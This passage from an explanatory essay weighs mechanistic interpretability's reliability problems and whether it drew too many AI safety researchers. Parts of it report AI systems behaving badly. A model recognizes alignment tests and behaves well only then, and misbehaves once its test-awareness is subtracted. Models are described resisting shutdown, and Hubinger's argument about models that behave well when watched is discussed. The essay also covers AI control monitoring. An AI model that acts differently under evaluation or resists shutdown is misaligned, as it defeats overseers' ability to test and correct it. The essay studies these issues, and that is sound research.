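These jobs could disappear quickly. Someone who joined Apollo in 2024 to do interpretability would probably have had to change subject or employer within two years, even though Apollo was expanding. A small nonprofit can be even less secure, since losing one large grant may force it to close.

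Newcomers who join a company may also have less freedom to talk about their work. A company that hopes to sell a technique has a reason to keep the details secret, while junior researchers depend on publications to get their next job. Goodfire has still published a good deal, and Bushnaq and his colleagues released the code for their method. One of the critics on LessWrong said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and that some of these agreements were themselves secret. McGrath declined to give details but said the agreements were no longer part of the company's standard paperwork. He accepted that this made it harder for the critic to trust Goodfire.

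## Was the new research reliable?

In his September 2025 guide, Neel Nanda warned newcomers not to trust a paper just because a well-known researcher had worked on it. He said he was sure that at least one paper he had co-authored in the past year or two was "substantially false". If one of the field's most experienced mentors expects this of his own papers, some work by people with less experience, or no mentor, is probably wrong too.

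Some critics said that newcomers presented old methods as new. Others said that the evidence was weak, that popular methods could mislead even careful users, or that too little of the work went through peer review. A paper can have any one of these faults without the others, since a reinvented method may work well and a carefully reviewed result may still be false.

### Old methods presented as new

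Saphra and Wiegreffe quote academics who complained on social media that the mechanistic community was rediscovering their work. In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to ROME, a paper from the same year, but two teams had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Language researchers had also published work on sparse representations since at least 2018, five years before Anthropic's paper set off a rush of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

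Much of this was probably ignorance rather than an attempt to take credit. Popular guides to the field often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could follow one carefully and never come across the older papers.

Newcomers also missed warnings in those papers. By 2019, language researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and simpler probes. In 2025, researchers reported that SAEs got broadly similar quality scores on random and trained transformers. Researchers who knew the history of probing might have made this comparison two years earlier.

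The complaint doesn't apply to all of the new research. Language researchers had described single attention heads with predictable patterns, but Anthropic's work on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe say it excited the older community too. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) report that mechanistic researchers defended their work as more detailed and therefore more revealing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the argument eventually led both sides to reconsider their methods. Despite their criticism, Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

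### Hand-picked examples and toy tasks

In early 2023, Stephen Casper argued that much of the best-known work relied on striking examples that the researchers had picked by hand. A large network contains so many groups of neurons that some will look meaningful by chance. If each of 1,000 groups has a 1% chance of looking like a convincing circuit, about ten will, and a paper that shows only those ten will seem persuasive. Casper complained that one of the original Circuits articles did not correct for this.

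Casper also discussed a neuron that Chris Olah and his co-authors had described in 2017 as responding to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars. He called the description a great hypothesis but didn't think the pictures showed a complete understanding of the neuron. The cars looked more like pool tables to him. This may be the neuron that Nick Cammarata reexamined in 2026, when he concluded that it detects pointy objects, including pool tables. If so, Casper was right to think the first description was incomplete.

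He also complained that researchers rarely explained why they had chosen a task, so readers couldn't tell how many other tasks they had tried and dropped. The tasks also had simple solutions that a person could guess, which made the network's method much easier to find. But people use neural networks mainly for problems whose solutions they can't write down.

Even a circuit that does its task well can be misleading. Casper cited a 2020 study in which researchers "trained" networks only by deleting parameters that didn't help with the task. Searching a model for a small part that scores well may therefore create a working circuit that the full model doesn't use.

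Casper did praise some of the work, including the tests in the study of indirect object identification (IOI), and he thought the analysis of modular addition left little room for doubt about how the network worked. In his AXRP interview that May, he said he would never argue that basic discoveries about networks weren't useful, but he put more emphasis on finding and fixing bugs. Christopher Potts defends interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but he also urges researchers to analyze problems that matter, not only toy problems that show off a method.

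Results from toy tasks are less useful, but they can be more reliable because a small network is much easier to check. A method that works on a toy task may not work on a language model.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's whole output. Because features often correspond to directions, researchers also began patching one direction at a time, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. If the model's output then changes as though the feature had changed, it is natural to conclude that the model stores the feature along that direction.

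Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this conclusion can be wrong. They give the example of a tiny network that outputs whatever number it receives. It has three hidden units:

- Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output.
- Unit 2 is always zero, but if something changed it, the network would add twice its value to the output.
- Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output.

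Only unit 3 does any work. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patching unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patching the direction between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row uses the direction in which units 1 and 2 rise together. The patch has to raise their sum from 1 to 5, its value in the other run, and keep the difference between them at 1. The units must therefore be 3 and 2. Unit 2 is now active, so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

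The patch only appears to show where the network stores its input. It uses a difference in unit 1, which doesn't affect the network's output, to switch on unit 2, which the network never otherwise uses.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They used a training method called distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in the IOI task. They searched an MLP that the original study had found to contribute little. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

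They then tried the same method on the residual stream, the running sum that every layer adds to. Patching the direction they found there reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name. In a similar check, they removed the part of the direction that the name mover heads can't read, and patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. So DAS can find a real representation, but researchers need these comparisons to recognize one.

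The problem is probably common. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on anything later. The activations for two prompts can therefore differ in many ways that don't affect the model's output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule out the problem, because their misleading direction also worked on names and sentence templates they hadn't used to find it.

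The result also helps explain why ROME, which edits facts by changing the weights of one MLP, can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as other researchers had found. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can work by activating a path the model doesn't normally use, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the Stanford researchers behind DAS, disagreed with much of this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They rejected the word "illusion" and called such directions real facts about how networks represent information. They showed that unit 3 in the tiny network also fails the same check, although everyone agrees that the network uses it to produce its output. After they removed the part of unit 3's direction that can't affect the output, patching gave 1.8 instead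 of 5.

The output is 1.8 because removing part of a direction shortens it, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 brings the output back to 5. But the misleading direction then passes the check too, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in such a small network.

Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas they often saw success rates of around 85% in their own work. Makelov's team had argued that one component rarely decides the answer alone, and that three components with effects this large would reliably change it.

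The effect, whatever it is called, can mislead someone who wants to know what a model does with ordinary text. Patching the whole component as well takes one more experiment and would have raised suspicion here.

In 2018, researchers had already found that some popular saliency maps didn't depend on whether the network had been trained. A 2021 study found that the texts that most activate a neuron could suggest conflicting meanings for it, depending on the dataset. Many of the beginner problems on Nanda's list involved looking at such texts.

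### Testing a whole explanation

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a stricter test. The researcher writes down each step of an explanation and says which part of the network performs it. A program then swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter.

Suppose that, according to an explanation, part A of a network checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. Then A should do the same thing for (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the program can swap A's activations between them. If part C is supposedly irrelevant, the program can take C's activations from any input. The program makes many such swaps at once. A large drop in performance means that the explanation is missing something.

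Redwood's researchers applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model. The usual two-head account recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. The account recovered 86% after they let the induction head compare three tokens in a row and made some other changes. Their explanation of a small model that checks whether brackets balance recovered 72% when they tested all its claims together.

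Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that these negative results led Redwood to abandon interpretability within months. He was glad they did. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and he suspected the reason so few others used causal scrubbing was that it was annoying to set up and made their explanations look bad.

A commenter replied that the test had been useful on small models. The explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under their own version of it, and Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had used similar tests to check their answers to Casper's puzzles.

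The test can't distinguish between two features that always occur together, and it can give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out parts working against the behavior, such as the negative name mover heads in IOI. One of the researchers later regretted having thought they knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 35% shows that the simple account of induction was incomplete, but not that exactly 35% of it was right.

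### More than one explanation

More than one explanation of a network can pass the same tests. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. It could instead detect "only the first" and "only the second" separately. Both methods give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks that had learned simple logical tasks and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't resolve this ambiguity, because different algorithms passed the causal tests and one algorithm could fit in several places.

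A beginner who finds a circuit with a high score should still look for others, though the explanations aren't necessarily equally good and large language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 conference paper, reports statistical tests of six published circuits. The researchers checked whether each circuit preserved the model's behavior, whether that behavior was confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit had unnecessary parts. The circuit for completing Python documentation passed the test for unnecessary parts. Removing 20% of the connections from each of two other circuits had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

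Random baselines are another safeguard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known experiment in which scientists scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity when they didn't correct for the number of places they had tested. Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by applying their method to an untrained network. If it finds equally convincing features there, they can't attribute those features to training. Results from Makelov's random MLP and from the SAEs trained on random transformers both raised this concern.

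### Peer review and machine-written papers

By 2024, mechanistic interpretability research had begun to move from unreviewed forum posts to conferences, but academic databases still recorded little of it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning".

Journals were too slow to guide a field that changed this quickly. In January 2023, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) submitted *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical paper on what makes an explanation faithful. The journal published it in May 2025. In between, SAEs became the field's most popular subject and Google DeepMind made basic research on them a lower priority.

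Conferences are faster, but their decisions depend partly on luck. Nanda cites an experiment at NeurIPS suggesting that a second committee would have rejected half of the papers the first had picked as spotlights. Reviewers can notice a missing citation or baseline, but they seldom have time to repeat the experiments. The IOI study was a conference paper, and other researchers questioned its faithfulness score only later.

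AI tools have since made reviewers' work harder. A polished draft with working code used to be some evidence that a person had spent weeks on the project and understood it, and reviewers now have to look for that evidence elsewhere. A paper written by AI can still report a sound experiment, though, and the program chairs of the July 2026 workshop had only an impression of how many submissions were low-quality AI-generated work.

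Nanda encourages beginners to use language models to code and to critique their drafts, but tells them not to let a model write the whole paper.

### Were beginners worse than professionals?

No published study seems to have compared beginners with experienced researchers on how often their results replicate or how often conferences accept their papers, so the evidence is limited to a handful of cases.

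Beginners made basic mistakes, including some that Nanda noticed in winning hackathon entries. A beginner without a mentor might have spent months building on such a mistake.

Professionals' mistakes were harder to spot and often had more influence. The usual account of induction heads, which came from Anthropic, was too simple even for Redwood's two-layer model. Large AI companies trained SAEs with millions of latents before anyone had shown that SAEs beat simpler methods on practical tasks.

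Some newcomers also helped expose the field's problems. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange did their work on patching at MATS. Bilal Chughtai, a former MATS scholar, helped show how fragile faithfulness scores were, and Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested SAE probes in Nanda's stream. These people had passed a demanding selection process and most had expert supervision, so their work is weak evidence of how reliable beginners working alone were. Much less is known about that group, because researchers rarely try to replicate obscure forum posts.

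Beginners may also have felt more pressure to report a success, since public research was their best way to get a job or a mentor. Nanda saw people strain to find a positive result because they thought nothing else was worth sharing. He said he often thought well of people who published careful negative results.

### What helped

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller and colleagues complained that most interpretability studies used their own improvised evaluations, which made methods hard to compare. In 2025, Mueller and others released MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which runs competing methods on the same tasks and models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of a name. DAS did best in the second part, and SAE latents did no better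 than ordinary neurons.

Shared tests make it harder for researchers to pick a flattering task or a weak method to compare against, but other checks are still needed. In MIB, a proposed location scores well if changing it alters the model's answer as predicted. Makelov's team had shown that changing a direction can have this effect even when the direction plays no part in the model's normal computation.

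Replications sometimes led people to revise the explanation of a result as well as the numbers, as in the dispute over how small networks perform group multiplication. Replication was feasible there because the networks were cheap to train, but few people could afford to repeat a study that required a new set of sparse autoencoders for a large model.

Nanda advises beginners to assume that a result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it. He tells them to list other explanations, design experiments to distinguish between them, and keep a running record of what they believe and why. He also wants them to search for earlier work before starting, which AI tools have made much easier. The advice is sensible, but nobody has measured how many people follow it or whether their results are more reliable.

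Published negative results varied widely in their influence. Redwood's results changed its own plans but, according to Shlegeris, had little influence on anyone else. Google DeepMind's results on SAEs got far more attention. One likely reason is that DeepMind's researchers compared SAEs with a method that worked better and needed less compute, so readers knew what to use instead. Redwood could show that an explanation was incomplete, but researchers who accepted this still had to find a better one.

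## Did interpretability take too many of AI safety's people?

Even if every interpretability paper were reliable, the people who wrote them might have done more good in other safety research. Critics often say the field is too big, but someone choosing a field only needs to know whether the next newcomer would reduce the risk from AI more by working on something else.

To show that interpretability took too many people, a critic has to estimate how much one more person adds to it and how much the same person would add in another field, and show that the person could have worked there. Average output per person can be misleading. Suppose 100 people in interpretability have produced 300 units of safety, or 3 each, and 10 people in a newer field have produced 20, or 2 each. If other people are already doing the best interpretability projects, the next person might add 1 unit in interpretability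 and 1.5 in the newer field, and should then choose the newer field despite its lower average. But a newcomer who is twice as good at interpretability as the typical entrant would add 2 units there and should choose interpretability, as should one who can't find a supervisor in the newer field.

Nobody can measure safety in units like this, so people in the debate rely on examples and judgment.

### Segerie's case against interpretability

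Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained at length in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that interpretability was taking too many of AI safety's people. He used interpretability in his own AI safety classes and thought he had sent too many people into it. At the end of ARENA's June 2023 course, 14 of the 16 projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

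These figures measure what people try first. ARENA participants had just practiced interpretability in the course, so it was a natural choice for a short project. By McAleese's 2025 count, only about a fifth of technical safety staff were at interpretability organizations, so beginners' projects are a poor guide to careers. Segerie himself was less confident that too many senior researchers worked on interpretability.

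Segerie went through Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them, often because he thought a more direct method existed. Nanda had suggested that companies might come to expect an interpretability check before releasing a model. Segerie answered, "Evals, evals, evals." He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a model, ordinary prompting would have played a large part in finding it.

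Segerie also quoted the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argued that some deceptive models might not contain a plan to deceive. A model could behave well whenever someone is watching because that is generally a good way to gain influence, without having planned what to do once nobody is watching, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for what to do in a jungle. There would be no such plan in the model's thoughts, so an auditor who could read all of them would still find nothing wrong.

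Segerie thinks listing all of a model's features wouldn't solve this, because features aren't dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to guns might only mean the model can recognize guns. A model's awareness of its own situation probably combines many harmless pieces, such as the date and what its users need, and removing them would make the model less useful.

### How the argument has held up

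Some later evidence supports Segerie, who expected models to do much of their thinking in English and thought that monitoring this text would be far easier than studying activations. When Nanda's colleagues investigated models that resisted shutdown, they only had to read the models' written reasoning and change the prompts.

A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what it is thinking. Wiblin gives the example of models that answer yes both when asked whether magnesium's atomic number is bigger than aluminum's and when asked the reverse. OpenAI's o3 already wrote some of its reasoning in a clipped shorthand, and future models might not write theirs out at all. Researchers would then need another way to find out what a model is thinking, which is a reason to keep some people working on interpretability now.

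Behavioral tests have also failed in a way that interpretability helped to fix. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This happened because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

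The 8% figure is rough because the intervention removed only part of the model's awareness and may have changed its behavior in other ways. Still, anyone relying on the original tests would have thought the model was much safer than it was.

Segerie also doubted that people could learn much new by looking inside a model. He cited a study of the chess program AlphaZero in which researchers had looked only for concepts people already knew. Later, a team led by Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted an unfamiliar concept from AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters, including former world champions. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this was the only example he knew of, and that it was "a big pain". The team's success shows that Segerie was too pessimistic about what was possible, but it doesn't show that such work is a good use of a newcomer's time.

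### What would people have done instead?

Segerie listed technical work to support regulation, benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, frightening demonstrations, research on making models robust to attack, and public outreach. He said he wouldn't argue much for any of them. He did claim that two makers of educational videos had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined, but gave no estimate for either.

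One commenter objected that Segerie had listed his alternatives without showing that they were valuable, but agreed that junior researchers probably gave interpretability too much weight, judging by Segerie's figures. Segerie conceded that he hadn't made the case for governance and coordination, and hoped to do so in another post. He also thought safety as a whole put too much into alignment, which meant that much of his argument would count against other technical work too.

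Robustness, one of the alternatives Segerie liked, had also produced a disappointing result. Redwood Research had trained a classifier to catch descriptions of injuries, then repeatedly trained it on examples that fooled it. The share of injuries it missed on ordinary test data fell from 2.5% to 0.003%, but people with a tool for finding mistakes could still fool it in 26 minutes on average, up from 13. Segerie acknowledged that the project had aimed to make attacks many times slower than that. A newcomer who left interpretability for robustness in 2023 would have joined another field with unsolved basic problems.

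The commenter also thought it was a mistake to demand a clear route from interpretability to safety. The comment argued that Galileo could hardly have justified astronomy by its practical uses, and that nobody could have predicted how electricity would be used before understanding it. Segerie reasonably replied that this argument proved too much, because it could defend almost any basic research.

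Another reader suggested that researchers who want to understand deep learning could instead work directly on mathematical theories of it, which safety researchers had mostly neglected. Interpretability would then be most useful for investigating whatever a theory failed to explain. A third reader was less impressed with the existing theories, since most gave no reason to expect a network trained on lists of Othello moves to represent the board.

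Some benefits of interpretability may count against it if the aim is to reduce risk. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defends the field's practical record partly by pointing out that the discovery of induction heads led to better model architectures. Segerie used the same discovery as evidence that interpretability could do harm by making AI more powerful.

### Redwood leaves, and Hendrycks argues from complexity

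Redwood Research is the clearest case of an organization that compared the options and switched away from interpretability. Segerie suspected it had left because its goals were easier to reach without interpretability. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris gave a narrower reason, saying its tests had shown that its explanations of models left out too much.

Redwood moved into AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. For example, a weaker model that people trust can check a stronger one's work. According to a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Shlegeris has said he spends most of his time on measures that AI companies could take on a low budget.

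Redwood's move from interpretability to control is better evidence than most, because Redwood had tried interpretability seriously and had already trained people in it. But the move shows only what Redwood's leaders thought would work for Redwood. Redwood was also among the first organizations to work on control, so its researchers could choose from the early projects, and someone who joined later would have had less to gain.

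Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had been skeptical of interpretability for years. He and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models, like the weather, are complex systems that people can't understand by starting from the smallest parts. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a description that short captured what the model does, people could probably build a much smaller model that did the same. A short explanation also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

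The argument is strong against trying to explain a whole model, but many uses of interpretability don't require that. Anthropic's researchers could make Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested without knowing how it did arithmetic or wrote poetry, though they needed some confidence that subtracting the direction had the intended effect.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that excited people and then disappointed them, including sparse autoencoders and pictures of what neurons respond to. In one case, DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in a single task, and those parts did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They would put fewer resources into it and plan as if it won't work, though they don't want all of it to stop.

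Their preferred alternative is representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns of activity spread across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is not a neutral judge. Representation engineering also studies a model's internals, and Anthropic's subtraction of a direction in Sonnet 4.5 looks a lot like it. Someone who took Hendrycks's advice might therefore do work that Nanda would call interpretability.

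Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the opposite view a month earlier in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He called for more interpretability research and was optimistic that it could produce something like an MRI scan for AI within 5 to 10 years. If powerful systems arrive before then, the scan will come too late to help with the first of them. That could be a reason to hurry or to work on something that will be ready sooner, depending on how much adding people would speed up the research. Amodei had as much of a stake in the question as Hendrycks, because Anthropic had one of the largest interpretability teams.

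### Could newcomers have switched?

In July 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability had probably attracted too many people relative to other safety research. He mentioned control and the study of models deliberately trained to misbehave as newer, promising areas with less teaching material. He also worried that few people seemed excited about making AI safe in the first place, for example by finding better ways to supervise it. His view is useful to critics because he had done more than almost anyone to bring people into interpretability.

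But he thought people in AI safety exaggerated how easily researchers could move between fields. He said he would be much less effective elsewhere, because he likes the problems and is motivated by quick feedback. He advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected area.

Wiblin, who was interviewing Nanda, found it hard to believe that many people of 19 or 20 were well suited to interpretability and badly suited to control. Nanda admitted he had no experimental data. He thought the differences mattered most among exceptional researchers, and that how much they mattered depended on what made those researchers exceptional. Someone driven and flexible could probably succeed in many fields, and people in control had told him they also valued good experimental scientists. His argument from personal fit is therefore strongest for a small number of people and has little bearing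 on the typical beginner.

Interpretability skills sometimes transfer to other safety work. Cody Rushing, one of Nanda's former MATS scholars, went on to work full-time on control at Redwood. Nanda thought people struggling to get into any safety field might benefit from learning some interpretability, because they could pick up technical skills cheaply and without joining a lab.

If this is right, a newcomer who starts in interpretability loses less if it turns out to be the wrong choice. But more people could also have worked on something else, which makes the critics' claim easier to support. It is hard to defend the field by arguing both that its researchers are irreplaceable where they are and that their skills are useful everywhere.

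The supply of supervisors also limits switching, because people can choose control only if someone in control has time to train or hire them. Nanda said he would be sad if someone who wasn't quite good enough for control, but would have been solid in interpretability, applied only to control and failed. He advised people to try several fields and apply widely, putting more effort into the neglected ones. Segerie had seen the same problem in interpretability, where MATS mentors were among the hardest to get a place with, and he thought people who tried hard and were rejected often lost their motivation.

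Some people in interpretability would not otherwise have worked on safety. Some MATS scholars, for example, would have been at technology companies. If interpretability drew them in, it added to AI safety's workforce. Segerie accepted that interpretability was very good at recruiting technical people, but thought most of them should move on from it once they had joined AI safety.

Nanda also pointed out that AI safety is tiny compared with the rest of AI, and he wanted far more people in every area of safety, including interpretability. That is a good reason for a machine-learning engineer to consider interpretability over building more powerful models, but it doesn't help people who have already decided to work on safety choose an area.

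### MATS changes its mix of mentors

MATS could change what newcomers worked on by choosing different mentors, without persuading any of them to switch. Rocket and colleagues point out that a cohort of about 60 is large relative to a field of roughly 500 technical researchers. MATS might steer the whole field by accident if it took too many mentors with one style of research.

When MATS considers a mentor, it therefore looks at who else it has chosen. It also asks whether the mentor could find junior researchers without its help, since a professor with plenty of good PhD applicants gains less from the program. Critics of interpretability need to make a similar comparison, based on the value of one more mentor rather than the average value of the field.

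After the winter 2023-24 program, MATS decided that it had too much mechanistic interpretability. It planned fewer mentors in that area and more in evaluations, control and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. It also planned to include at least two mentors in technical AI governance that summer. But the planned cut was modest, and because the program was growing, the number of scholars working on interpretability would hardly have changed.

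For the following winter, MATS turned down most of the interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors. It gave the places to mentors in other fields, so scholars evidently had other areas to work in, although governance mentors had been harder to find. MATS and its advisers relied on their own judgment, and it is hard to see how they could have checked whether the new mix of mentors reduced risk more than the old one.

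Changing the mix of mentors also changes which scholars get in, because a mentor in control will often pick someone whom an interpretability mentor would have turned down. AI safety as a whole can therefore shift toward control even if nobody who is good at interpretability stops working on it.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Some interpretability researchers changed direction without leaving their teams. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would now choose problems that suited its skills and mattered for making advanced AI go well, and use the simplest method that worked.

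The team also wanted researchers to test themselves on what it calls proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a goal that is harder to measure. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had made progress toward the real goal. The team thought its own work on sparse autoencoders had failed this test. It had spent much of 2024 on that work and improved the standard scores, but it couldn't say what a slightly better score meant for safety.

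Their favorite example was Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda noted that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

The team accepted that much of what it proposed was no longer mechanistic interpretability, and didn't think the label mattered much. Its researchers could bring their tools and experience to problems they considered more important. This answers part of the critics' complaint, at least for people already in the field. It also makes headcounts harder to interpret, because someone on an interpretability team may now spend their time reading a model's written reasoning.

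Hendrycks welcomed the change and thanked Nanda for announcing it openly, since most people change direction quietly. He thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah for the field's long dominance.

Others thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter argued that scientists rarely make great discoveries by asking which project will have the most impact within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful before developing them. The commenter worried that a generation of safety researchers was settling for small improvements and might forget that anyone had hoped to understand intelligence. But the commenter considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of the other work they were criticizing.

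Another commenter replied that many people sincerely believe small improvements can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress happens this way. A third pointed out that scientific curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worried everyone.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more specific objection that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that testing it against less demanding methods on practical tasks selects for whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It argues that researchers should commit either to understanding or to results. The risk of selecting for scores is real, but when DeepMind's researchers pursued understanding without such tests, they could not tell whether they were making progress.

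The DeepMind team thought more researchers who shared its goals should take the pragmatic approach, but it did not call for an end to ambitious work. It couldn't rule out that reverse engineering would succeed with more time and money. Some people are still trying, including researchers at Goodfire who break a model's parameters into simpler parts. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that some of the field should keep working on full reverse engineering, though he thought the current share was too high.

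A commenter on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* made a related point about safety research as a whole. The commenter thought one could reasonably argue that more people should work on the vague problems that offer little feedback but might matter more. But the commenter also called these problems "utterly soul grinding" to work on, so steering beginners toward them may produce less research than the problems' importance would suggest.

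It is hard to tell how far newcomers have followed these changes, because neither MATS's 2026 figures nor that year's surge in workshop submissions shows how many people were still choosing interpretability.
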